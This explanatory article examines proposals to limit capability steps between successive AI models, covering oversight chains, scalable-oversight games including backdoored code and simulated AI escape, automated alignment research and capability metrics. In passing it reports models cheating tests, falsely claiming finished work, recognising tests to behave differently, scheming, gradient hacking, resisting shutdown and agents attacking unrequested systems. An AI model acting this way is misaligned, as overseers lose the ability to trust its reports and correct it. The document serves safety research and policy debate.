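# Deliberately limiting capability increments between successive trained and released AI models

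## What a step between AI models is, and what limiting it means

Limiting capability increments is a proposed safety practice in which an AI developer makes each new model only a little more capable than the last model that people have studied and used. A capability increment, or step, is the difference in capability between a model and the earlier model it is compared with. A step limit sets how large a step may be before the developer must run tests, add safeguards or obtain approval.

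The hope is that if the step between models is small, most of what engineers learned about the old model will still be true of the new one. OpenAI's statement of principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*, says that to make the next system safe, developers should "learn from the current system". It also describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

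Much of what engineers want to learn concerns alignment, or how well a system's behaviour matches human values, instructions, goals and intent. For example, OpenAI counts it as misalignment when a system causes unintended harm while acting on a user's behalf, or when it undermines human control.

In autumn 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve its models more slowly. He did so because AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He published a sequel on 30 November, and OpenAI's leaders published their own statement on pace within hours. Neither company made the size of the steps between models its main subject, and the terms used in the debate are loose, so this section begins with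 how a model is made.

### How developers make a model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is called a weight. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by running examples through the network and adjusting them whenever the output is wrong.

Pretraining comes first and often takes the most computation. The model trains on a vast body of data, and a language model learns to predict what comes next in a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. The result is a network with general knowledge and abilities that developers have not yet shaped into an assistant. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review for policymakers, calls this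 a base model.

Post-training is the further training that developers give the base model. In fine-tuning, they train it on curated feedback and specialised data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, and a scoring procedure marks the attempts. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

A step can come from pretraining or post-training. Pachocki regards most techniques other than pretraining as ways to harness intelligence that pretraining has already produced. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that capability gains since January 2025 had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, which lets it work through a problem before it answers.

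OpenAI's figures fit both views, at different times. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads them as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart, and then renewed improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts it. If Mowshowitz's reading is right, a rule based only on pretraining would have missed nearly all of the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

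Better algorithms and data let a developer get more out of the same number of calculations, so raw computation is an imperfect guide to the scale of a training run. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for these improvements, so that one can compare runs that used different methods. If a run uses twice as many calculations as its predecessor, with methods that need half as many calculations for the same result, it has four times the effective compute. The adjustment may be large in practice. A commenter from the evaluation organisation METR, whom thezvi quotes, thinks that efficiency gains account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

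Training a large model can take months, and engineers save copies of the weights along the way. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a working model that engineers can test, return to if the run goes wrong, or continue training. In policy debates, the word also has a second meaning. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, a news summary of Amodei's first essay, describes a "checkpoint system" in which a model that reaches a defined level of capability needs evidence of specific safety properties before it may advance or go into use. "Capability threshold" is a clearer name for this requirement, which has nothing to do with saved copies.

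### Internal steps, public steps and the frontier

After a model is trained, the developer's staff test it and use it, sometimes for research on the next model. Engineers combine it with other components, such as a user interface and content filters, to make a product. The developer may release the model to the public months after training, or not at all.

These stages matter to rule-makers because a duty that begins at release comes too late to cover what happens inside the company before then. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with five elements, including risk assessment. According to a Japanese summary, Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Amodei wants developers to assess risk when they begin to train a new frontier model, when they begin to use it internally, and at general release.

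A developer's staff and the public get models at different times, so each developer has two series of steps. An internal step is the change from one model used inside the developer to the next, whether or not the developer releases them. A public step is the change from one model available outside the developer to the next.

The two series can differ widely. Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* cites a message in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. During those months, most outsiders could judge the company's progress only by its older models. For OpenAI, thezvi noted a gap in pretraining between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model.

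The frontier is the highest capability that any existing model has reached. An unreleased model may hold the frontier without the public having any way to know. Not every step moves the frontier. A developer that trails its rivals can take a very large step beyond its own previous model, leaving its staff with an unfamiliar system, and still be behind the leader.

### Step size, speed and ceiling

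A step limit restricts how much more capable one model can be than the one before it. A speed limit restricts how much capability can rise in a given time, and a ceiling restricts the level it can reach. Much of the writing on "pacing" does not keep these three distinct.

In his September essay, Amodei asked for "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" and stressed that pacing does not mean halting training. His November essay also uses the language of speed, and headline writers repeated it, as in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The measure behind that headline is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. The rule does not limit how much better the next model may be.

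The same goes for Anthropic's other announcement that day. The company moved the pretraining of its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*, 2026). The delay lengthens the time between models but does not limit the size of the step.

OpenAI leans towards a ceiling. Its *People must remain in control of the future* calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", where superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability. The ceiling could rise as people's capabilities grow and as confidence in safety techniques increases. OpenAI also wants successive capability thresholds that developers could pass only after showing that they have sufficient safeguards. Such thresholds work as a step limit if they are close together and developers have to stop at each one.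 If they are far apart, a developer can go from one to the next in a single large step.

These terms are easily confused, as in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The headline refers to a speed limit, and the opening paragraph describes an industry-wide cap. But Pachocki, quoted further down, describes a threshold when he asks for "a first limit on development" and a statement of what developers must achieve before going beyond it.

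Some critics reject all such limits as too weak and want development to stop. Amodei considers stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable. OpenAI founders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever took a similar view in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), where they wrote that stopping the creation of superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime.

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, disagrees. He compares AI development to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He first took Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to 50 km/h, but revised that to 85 after the 14-day announcement. He thinks the driver has to stop in either case. His analogy covers speed but not step size. A step limit would restrict how far the car may go before the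 driver gets out and checks the ground ahead.

### An illustration: sixteen points in a year

Limiting the size of steps is different from limiting the speed of progress. Suppose the score of a developer's best model rises by 16 points in a year on an index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into a single score. The developer could make that gain in one step of 16 points, or in eight steps of 2 points about six and a half weeks apart. Speed is step size divided by the interval between steps, so it is the same in both cases. A speed limit of 16 points a year would allow either path, but a step limit of 2 points would allow only the eight small steps.

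Suppose a proper study of a new model takes ten weeks. With one large step, the team has plenty of time, but everything it learned beforehand concerns a model 16 points weaker. With small steps, each model is closer in capability to the one before it, but the second model arrives three and a half weeks before the study of the first ends. A team that studies one model at a time can finish five studies in a year, while the developer produces eight models.

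More teams would only partly help. Even if every model gets its own team, each study still ends after the next model has arrived, and each new model is two steps, or 4 points, above the last model whose study is finished. That gap is much better than 16 points, but it stays at 4 only because the example fixes the pace of new models, which a step limit alone does not do. A developer could take a 2-point step every week, obey the limit, and be 20 points beyond a given model by the time its study was complete.

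So a step limit allows the intended learning only if it is combined with a minimum interval at least as long as the study. With steps of at most 2 points and at least ten weeks between them, the developer can take five steps in a year and gains about 10 points instead of 16. Together, the two rules limit speed to the largest permitted step divided by the shortest permitted interval. To gain 16 points a year while keeping the ten-week interval, the developer would need steps of a little over 3 points. A minimum interval without a step limit leaves time for study but then allows a jump of any size.

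Ten weeks is arbitrary, but it falls within the range Amodei proposes for a legally required wait. Mynavi News reports that he wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The 14 days of Anthropic's experiment would cover a fifth of the study.

The example also shows why a step limit has to specify which models it covers, those used internally or those released to the public. If the developer builds all eight models, uses each one internally and releases only the last, its internal steps are 2 points each and its public step is 16. None of these rules limits how high capability can eventually go, since it can keep rising indefinitely at 10 points a year in small, well-studied steps.

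Proposals for keeping steps small, or far enough apart in time to study, use five methods: fixed ratios between training runs and safety tests, reviews of checkpoints during training, capability thresholds, waiting periods between generations, and gradual release to the public.

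## The argument that small steps keep alignment lessons valid

All five methods rest on the hope that what engineers learned from one model still holds for a slightly better one. By taking many small steps, they could then reach very capable models without ever having to deal with an unfamiliar one. For that to work, four premises have to be true:

1. Tests and training methods that worked on one model also work on a slightly more capable one.
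2. A model that engineers have good reason to trust can help them check its near successor.
3. When something goes wrong after a small step, the failure is small enough for people to notice and repair.
4. People have time to repair it before the next step.

This argument is easy to believe for a single small step between two of today's models, but harder for a long series of steps toward increasingly capable models.

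### Whether old tests work on a new model

Small steps work well when a method fails gradually. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an example in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book about superintelligent AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their example, aliens offer Earth great wealth for one successful interstellar delivery, and destruction if the delivery fails. Physicists who know only Newton's laws have extensive evidence for them, but they would still fail because the laws become inaccurate near the speed of light.

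Yudkowsky and Soares mean this as a warning, but Newton's laws become inaccurate gradually as speed increases. They underestimate a spacecraft's momentum by 0.5% at a tenth of the speed of light, 13% at half and 56% at nine-tenths. A space agency that could raise its speeds a little at a time, and measure every flight, would see the error growing long before it lost a ship. A step limit is meant to put AI engineers in the same position.

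Some tests of AI models may fail more suddenly. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki expects current methods of auditing alignment to get worse and models to become more aware of when someone is testing or training them. A model that recognises a test can behave well during it and differently afterwards. So a test that worked on one model could fail on a slightly better one, if the improvement lets the new model recognise the test. If recognition rises gradually, engineers who measure it would get some warning.

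They also can't test for abilities they haven't thought of. Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, points out that nobody predicted which abilities OpenAI's models would gain at each level of log-perplexity (a model's average error in predicting unseen text).

### Whether a model can check its successor

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) tested whether weak models can supervise stronger ones, using models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family. The researchers trained a larger model on a smaller model's labels, some of which were wrong. They then measured how much of the gap between the small model's performance and that of a large model trained on correct labels had been recovered. For example, if the small model scores 60% and the large model would score 80% with correct labels, a large model that scores 70% after training on the small model's labels has recovered half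 the gap.

On chess puzzles, the larger model could recover more than 40% of the gap when its supervisor was only a little smaller, but almost nothing when its supervisor was one of the smallest models. So the researchers tried a chain in which the small model labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which labelled puzzles for the next, through two intermediate sizes up to the largest. This recovered more of the gap than a single step did, especially for the largest models.

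Outside chess, the chain helped only slightly on ordinary language tasks and not at all in predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the closest of the three tasks to real alignment training. Burns and colleagues think this makes sense. In chess, a larger gap between supervisor and student made the student recover less, so dividing the gap helped. In the other tasks, a larger gap did not have this effect, so there was no such loss for the intermediate models to reduce.

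Their results on copied mistakes are mixed too. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, students often improved at first and then got worse as they began to fit their supervisor's errors, while students with a smaller gap usually kept improving. But larger students agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did. In a chain of small steps, each student is close to its supervisor in size and may be more likely to pass on its mistakes.

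*Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) describes the same pattern in chess, with good recovery across small gaps and worse recovery across large ones. But Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result from chains of models in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*. In their method, the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores them token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). They used reinforcement learning to make a half-billion-parameter model good at mathematics, then either had it teach a larger model directly or passed its skill up through intermediate sizes.

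All eight chains did worse than direct teaching, by small margins of half a point to nearly three points, and longer chains ended slightly lower than shorter ones. Under the basic version of the method, the largest student, with 14 billion parameters, scored 76.8% with a chain and 77.7% without one. One intermediate model scored 53.0%, far above the original expert's 39.8%, but was a slightly worse teacher than the expert for the next size up. Bao and colleagues suggest that each stage may pass on only part of what the expert learned.

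These experiments are about passing on skill, and none of the students was trying to fool its teacher. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied contests between an overseer, the Guard, and an opponent, Houdini, that tries to get past it. They had language models play both roles in four games and gave each model an Elo rating for each role. Under the Elo system, which comes from chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent is expected to win about one game in eleven.

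The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. They then estimated the chance that every step succeeds in a chain where a trusted Guard oversees a slightly stronger Houdini, which becomes the Guard for the next one. The table gives these estimates for a last Houdini whose general rating is 400 points above the first Guard's, assuming the best number of steps for each game.

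| Game | What happens | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify and vote out one hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Two models argue for opposite answers and a judge, the Guard, picks one | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini hides malicious behaviour in a program and the Guard inspects it | 10.0% |
| Wargames | An AI in a simulated company tries to escape and a monitor tries to stop it | 9.4% |

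The figure for Debate makes oversight look better than it is, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In the other games, oversight fails in almost nine cases out of ten, and the failure rate rises as the gap grows.

More steps do not always help, because each step adds another contest and the Guard has to win them all. Engels and colleagues found that several steps are best when the Guard has the advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and that one step appears best when Houdini has the advantage. Suppose a Guard wins 99% of games against an equal, and that game skill rises one for one with general ability. Over a gap of 400 points, its chance of success is 91% with one step and 94% with two, but falls slightly with three or more. Over the same gap, a Guard that wins only 40% of games against an equal has a 6% chance with one step and about one chance in 40,000 with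 ten.

In games that strongly favour the Guard, the best number of steps approaches one step per 174 points of general ability. With more steps than that, the harm from the extra contests outweighs the benefit of the smaller gaps. In Backdoor Code, the researchers found that two steps are best for a range of gaps, but a single step is best again for larger gaps, because the ability to plant working backdoors rises faster with general ability than the ability to catch them.

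The researchers calculated results for these chains instead of running the chains. They based the calculation on single contests between ordinary models told to play a part, and assumed that the result of one step does not affect the next. They acknowledge that real steps may depend on each other in ways that make errors compound.

### Errors that nobody notices

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) examines how such errors could arise. It models AI development as a numbered sequence of agents. Copies of Agent N work with human researchers to study how to align Agent N+1, and together they produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1,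 which then helps to assess Agent N+2.

The hope, as they describe it, is that a small gap at each stage keeps the research needed to align the next agent within the current agent's abilities. To test this plan at its best, they set aside the possibilities that the agents sabotage the research and that the researchers know they have found no way to align the next agent. They still think the plan could fail, because researchers could wrongly believe they had succeeded.

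Nobody can measure alignment directly, because a developer can't safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm just to see what it does. Researchers instead use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results mean for the powerful model. People often get this kind of question wrong, and they have no known answers to check against. If developers train agents to produce research that human reviewers approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones that reviewers miss.

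Current models already make cruder errors. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished in 29% of samples. People can catch most such errors today, but Bowkis and colleagues expect this to become more difficult as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

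Separate pieces of evidence can also be wrong for the same reason. Suppose, for illustration, that ten papers each conclude that Agent N+1 is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if they all rest on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, that chance rises to one in five. The authors worry that nobody will know which assumptions the papers share. Agents that share training data and methods will also tend to share blind spots.

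The closer two models are, the more engineers can learn about the new one from the old one. But if they are close because they share data, methods and perhaps weights, the old model is also more likely to miss the new one's flaws. Smaller steps don't solve this problem and might make it worse. And if an agent invents a flawed way to measure alignment, every later study that uses the measure will have the same flaw.

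In most sciences, later work would eventually expose such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance thought to carry light waves, until experiments and then Einstein's theory led them to abandon it. Their mistake lasted for decades without putting anyone in danger, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI developers can't rely on later correction, because a mistaken assessment could lead them to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. This argument is convincing for models that could do catastrophic harm, but less so for weaker models, whose misbehaviour, as Bowkis and colleagues say, is often easy to catch.

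### Catching a failure in time to repair it

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* is more hopeful, arguing that even if developers can't solve alignment, they can catch and fix misaligned models. It compares safeguards to the bumpers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter.

The researcher Sam Marks, quoted in a reader's comment on Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), suggests that AI systems may start to deceive people before they are any good at it. If so, engineers who increase capability in small steps are likely to first encounter a model that deceives badly, which they can study. A large step might go straight from a model that does not deceive to one that deceives well.

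But a model that is only slightly more capable than the last one can still cause a large failure. How much damage it can do depends on its total ability and on what its users let it control, not on the size of the improvement. Some failures also appear only when large numbers of people use the model.

Yudkowsky argues that the means of repair can also fail. His example is Viking 1, a NASA probe that landed on Mars in the 1970s. Its engineers built it to accept software updates by radio so they could fix problems remotely. In 1982 they sent an update to help with its ageing battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The probe could no longer receive updates, so they could not undo the mistake. One commenter objects that more careful checking on Earth could have prevented this. Retraining or shutdown could also fail if a model learned to resist them.

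Another commenter compares the problem to steering, where a system that drifts off course can recover only if someone corrects it faster than it drifts. A step limit does not ensure this, as the ten-week study in the previous section showed, because a developer can take small steps very quickly. Pachocki expects AI to speed up safety research too, but according to Free Press Journal he doubts that safety research will speed up enough to match the possible acceleration in pretraining.

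### Dividing sixteen points into steps

Simple arithmetic can show when smaller steps reduce the total risk. The formula and numbers below are the author's illustration, and nobody has measured the real values.

Suppose a developer wants to raise capability by a distance D, in n equal steps. Each step has some risk of a failure that nobody can repair. One part of that risk, c(D/n)ᵏ, depends on the size of the step. The number c sets how large this part is, and k sets how quickly it grows as the step gets bigger. The other part, e, is the same for every step, however small. It might come from a mistake in the safety assessment or an error in handing work from one model to the next. Adding up the risks of all the steps gives a total of at most

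cDᵏn¹⁻ᵏ + ne

If k = 1, halving the step size halves the size-related risk of each step but doubles the number of steps needed. The first term therefore stays at cD while the second grows, so smaller steps only increase the total risk.

If k = 2, a step half as large has a quarter of the size-related risk, so dividing the distance helps. Take D = 16, c = 0.002 and e = 0.005:

| Number of steps | Risk from step size | Fixed risk | Total |
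|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.005 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.013 | 0.200 | 0.21 |

Ten steps are much safer than one, but forty are about twice as risky as ten. The best step size in this example is about 1.6 points, whatever the total distance. Smaller steps become worthwhile only if the developer reduces the fixed risk, e. If better checking cut e to 0.001, the best number of steps would rise to about 23 and the total risk would fall below 0.05.

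The case for small steps therefore depends on k being greater than 1. The chess experiment loosely resembles this case, since supervision got worse as the gap grew and intermediate models helped. The mathematics experiment, where every added stage made the result slightly worse, more closely resembles a case where the fixed loss from each step dominates. We can't infer the value of k for alignment failures from either experiment.

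The result changes if unnoticed errors accumulate. Suppose each step leaves behind a few such errors, so that the fixed risk rises by 0.001 with each step. The total risk then rises to 0.15 for ten steps and 0.99 for forty. The best plan is now seven steps, with a total of 0.13. So if errors build up at every handover, the developer should take fewer, larger steps.

An abrupt change adds the same risk however small the steps are. Suppose an ability that makes existing tests useless appears somewhere in the sixteen points. Whether the developer takes one step or forty, one of them has to introduce that ability. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training. If Agent N+1 learns to do this, all the earlier research that assumed it couldn't will become invalid at once. Small steps still make the cause easier to find if someone notices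 that the tests have stopped working, because little else has changed.

Even a tiny risk per step adds up if the steps never end. Engels and colleagues express this as a half-life. If every step has a 1% risk of permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control falls to one half after 69 steps. With ten weeks between steps, that takes about 13 years. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post notes that in an endless series of independent attempts, the risk of the nth attempt has to shrink faster than 1/n to avoid eventual failure.

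The formula leaves out learning, which is the main reason to take small steps. If each study makes the next steps safer, c and e will fall over time, and a long series could be much safer than calculated here. But this happens only if developers learn something from each model and what they learn is correct.

### The attempt that nobody can practise

Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a perfect record of small steps would leave one problem. They call the period when no AI system or group of systems could kill everyone "Before", and the period when one could, if it preferred to, "After". Engineers can only test their methods Before, but the methods have to work After. *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's earlier list of reasons for pessimism, likewise argues that failure on the first really dangerous try is fatal.

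They illustrate it with a co-worker called Bob, whom you are thinking of making dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of a town, to see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople are watching Bob and can still beat him up, so you would learn little from his good behaviour about what he would do with an army. Similarly, engineers could trick an AI into believing that it has a chance to take over, but they would be testing a model weak enough to be fooled, and the model they are worried about might recognise the trick.

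This objection applies however small the last step is. A model only slightly more capable than its predecessor could still be the first able to win if it turned against people. A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* says that moving continuously from Before to After "does not change the need to generalize across them".

*On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) ties the critical try to the first point, if there is one, at which AI systems could disempower all humans if they tried. Carlsmith doesn't think this rules out learning from experience. Developers can learn from failures that don't kill everyone, for example by catching an AI that tries to take over and fails. People have also succeeded at hard things on the first try, such as landing on the Moon, by practising in safer conditions that were similar enough. But he acknowledges the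 worry that such practice may not be possible with AI.

The disagreement is largely about how much of what developers learn from earlier models carries over to later ones. In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, a reader quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the claim that alignment has to work on the first critical try with the claim that nobody can learn anything useful beforehand. Yudkowsky does not defend the second claim in his post, and accepts that earlier space missions taught engineers a great deal and that the Mars Observer probe would have failed much sooner without them. The probe was still lost in 1993, probably because fuel vapours had leaked into its pipes during eleven months in space, which no test on Earth had reproduced.

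*A non-review* also questions whether there is a single point of no return. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung brings a bigger reward until the top one explodes and kills everyone. The reviewer replies that experience with AI so far does not suggest the world works like this. Some researchers have also become more optimistic. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

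Success so far is weak evidence about the hardest case, though. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that alignment could still turn out to be as difficult as the Apollo programme, and that little of the evidence to date rules this out. Small steps can make the first dangerous model very similar to the last safe one, but they don't give engineers a safe way to observe what that model does when it has a real chance to take over. Developers would therefore need either a reliable theory of how a model's behaviour changes with its options or a way to ensure that no AI system ever gets that chance.

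## How to measure the size of a step

Developers need a unit of measurement to limit the size of a step. They could count the computation used to make a model or test what the finished model can do. The choice matters because different measures can give very different results. The step from OpenAI's GPT-4 to its GPT-5.2 is tiny on one scale and huge on another.

### Raw and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. For pretraining, engineers commonly estimate it as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The developer knows this figure before the run begins, and an inspector could check it roughly from the number of chips and the hours they ran.

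But raw compute leaves out improvements in methods and data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated the size of these improvements from 2019 to 2025. They took a published training method and a public body of training text from each year, then trained small models on different combinations of the two. Over the whole period, better data cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 12, and better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44. A rule that held raw compute at its 2019 level would have allowed all of that progress. Patel and Han caution that data quality may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well.

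A developer could also shift computation to stages that such a rule does not count. If the rule limits only pretraining, for example, the developer could use more computation for reinforcement learning or let the finished model reason longer before it answers.

Effective compute is meant to account for better methods and data. To calculate it, researchers train models of several sizes with the old method and plot their performance against compute. They then estimate how much compute the old method would need to match the new model. The result depends on how they measure performance. Patel and Han used ten fairly easy benchmarks because their models had trained on different kinds of text, which ruled out prediction error. For the largest models, researchers also have to extend the curve far beyond any run they have made with the old method, because nobody would pay for a giant training run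 with outdated methods just to check the estimate. A developer that chooses the benchmarks and fits the curve therefore has some freedom to make a step look small.

Knowing a model's effective compute exactly would not be enough to know how much more capable it is than its predecessor. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, which its author calls speculative, tries to convert increases in effective compute into gains in capability for AI systems that already match top human experts. It estimates that a tenfold increase would let a developer run three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations better within a given profession. An improvement of that size would take a median human lawyer to about the 88th percentile of lawyers.

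The estimate rests partly on exams. GPT-4 used perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5 and scored about one standard deviation higher, though the gain was only half a standard deviation on the SAT and 1.4 on the verbal part of the GRE. Other methods give larger numbers for each tenfold increase. The training curve of AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, suggests two to four standard deviations, and the correlation between brain size and IQ suggests two to six. Redwood Research settles on a little more than one, "with huge error bars". In a profession of two million people, about five standard deviations separate the median worker from the best. So a limit of one tenfold increase per step could allow a modest improvement or one close to that entire gap.

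### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Each benchmark can distinguish between models only over a limited range of capability. If two models both score 99% on an easy test, or both score 0% on a hard one, the test can't be used to measure how far apart they are. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale that covers a wider range.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical model behind it. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

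score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α describes how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 73%, and a model one unit below scores 27%.

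This lets researchers compare models that never took the same easy test. Suppose an old model scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a harder one, both with α = 1. The harder benchmark is then two units more difficult. If a new model scores 73% on the harder benchmark, it is two units more capable than the old model and should score about 95% on the easy one. Ho and colleagues applied this method to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, finding the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores.

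The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, and GPT-5 scored 2.65 on that scale. The published index stretches and shifts the scale so that GPT-5 scores 150.

A single number also hides differences between kinds of ability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involves images. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on the ECI and on two other measures, all of which focus heavily on mathematics and programming. It found no acceleration on a fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Computers can check answers in mathematics and programming, which makes reinforcement learning easier. A ten-point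 step may therefore be large in those fields and small elsewhere.

Developers who want to sell a model have a reason to raise its benchmark scores, for example by training it on similar problems, but a step limit would give them a reason to lower those scores. They could make a new model look only slightly better than the last by testing it with less time to reason or with worse software tools. Another problem is that nobody can calculate a model's index score until the model has been trained and tested. The newest benchmarks matter most for measuring the next step, but their difficulty is the least certain because few models have done well on them yet.

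### Time horizons

METR measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and has the model attempt the same ones. Tasks that take people longer are usually harder for the model, so METR fits a curve for the model's chance of success against the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and a stricter version uses 80%.

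A time horizon is easier to picture than an index score, and the two are closely related. Ho and colleagues found that each extra unit of capability multiplied the time horizon by roughly the same factor. The blog post *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five ECI points.

The same post argues that these horizons greatly overstate what models can do in ordinary work. OpenAI and Google have published figures on how often AI succeeds at their internal tasks. According to the post, the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after an adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools) and about nine minutes at Google. Horizons estimated from the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the difference arises because METR times people with general skills, and a specialist may finish the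 same task up to ten times faster.

The difference between real horizons and METR's matters for a step limit only if the ratio between them changes, because with a fixed ratio a doubling on one scale is also a doubling on the other. According to the post, the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than projections from METR's chart. On that evidence, steps in practical work were smaller than the benchmark results implied. Developers could also widen the difference by training on tasks like METR's, or hide a step by testing the model carelessly.

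### Log-perplexity

Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts text before any post-training. Engineers give the model text that was not in its training data and record the probability it assigns to each actual next token. They take the logarithm of each probability, reverse the sign and average the results. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would score zero, and one that gave each a probability of 50% would score 0.69 with natural logarithms.

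On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published these scores for OpenAI's models, along with the abilities that had appeared at each level. The table combines them with details from Free Press Journal. The middle column gives the geometric mean of the probabilities for the correct tokens, converted from the scores assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Abilities |
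|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | New abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Further new abilities, which OpenAI cannot yet name |

The probabilities rise by only a few percentage points between rows, but the abilities change a lot. Pachocki concedes Yudkowsky's point that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear in which row.

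Progress on this scale has become much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

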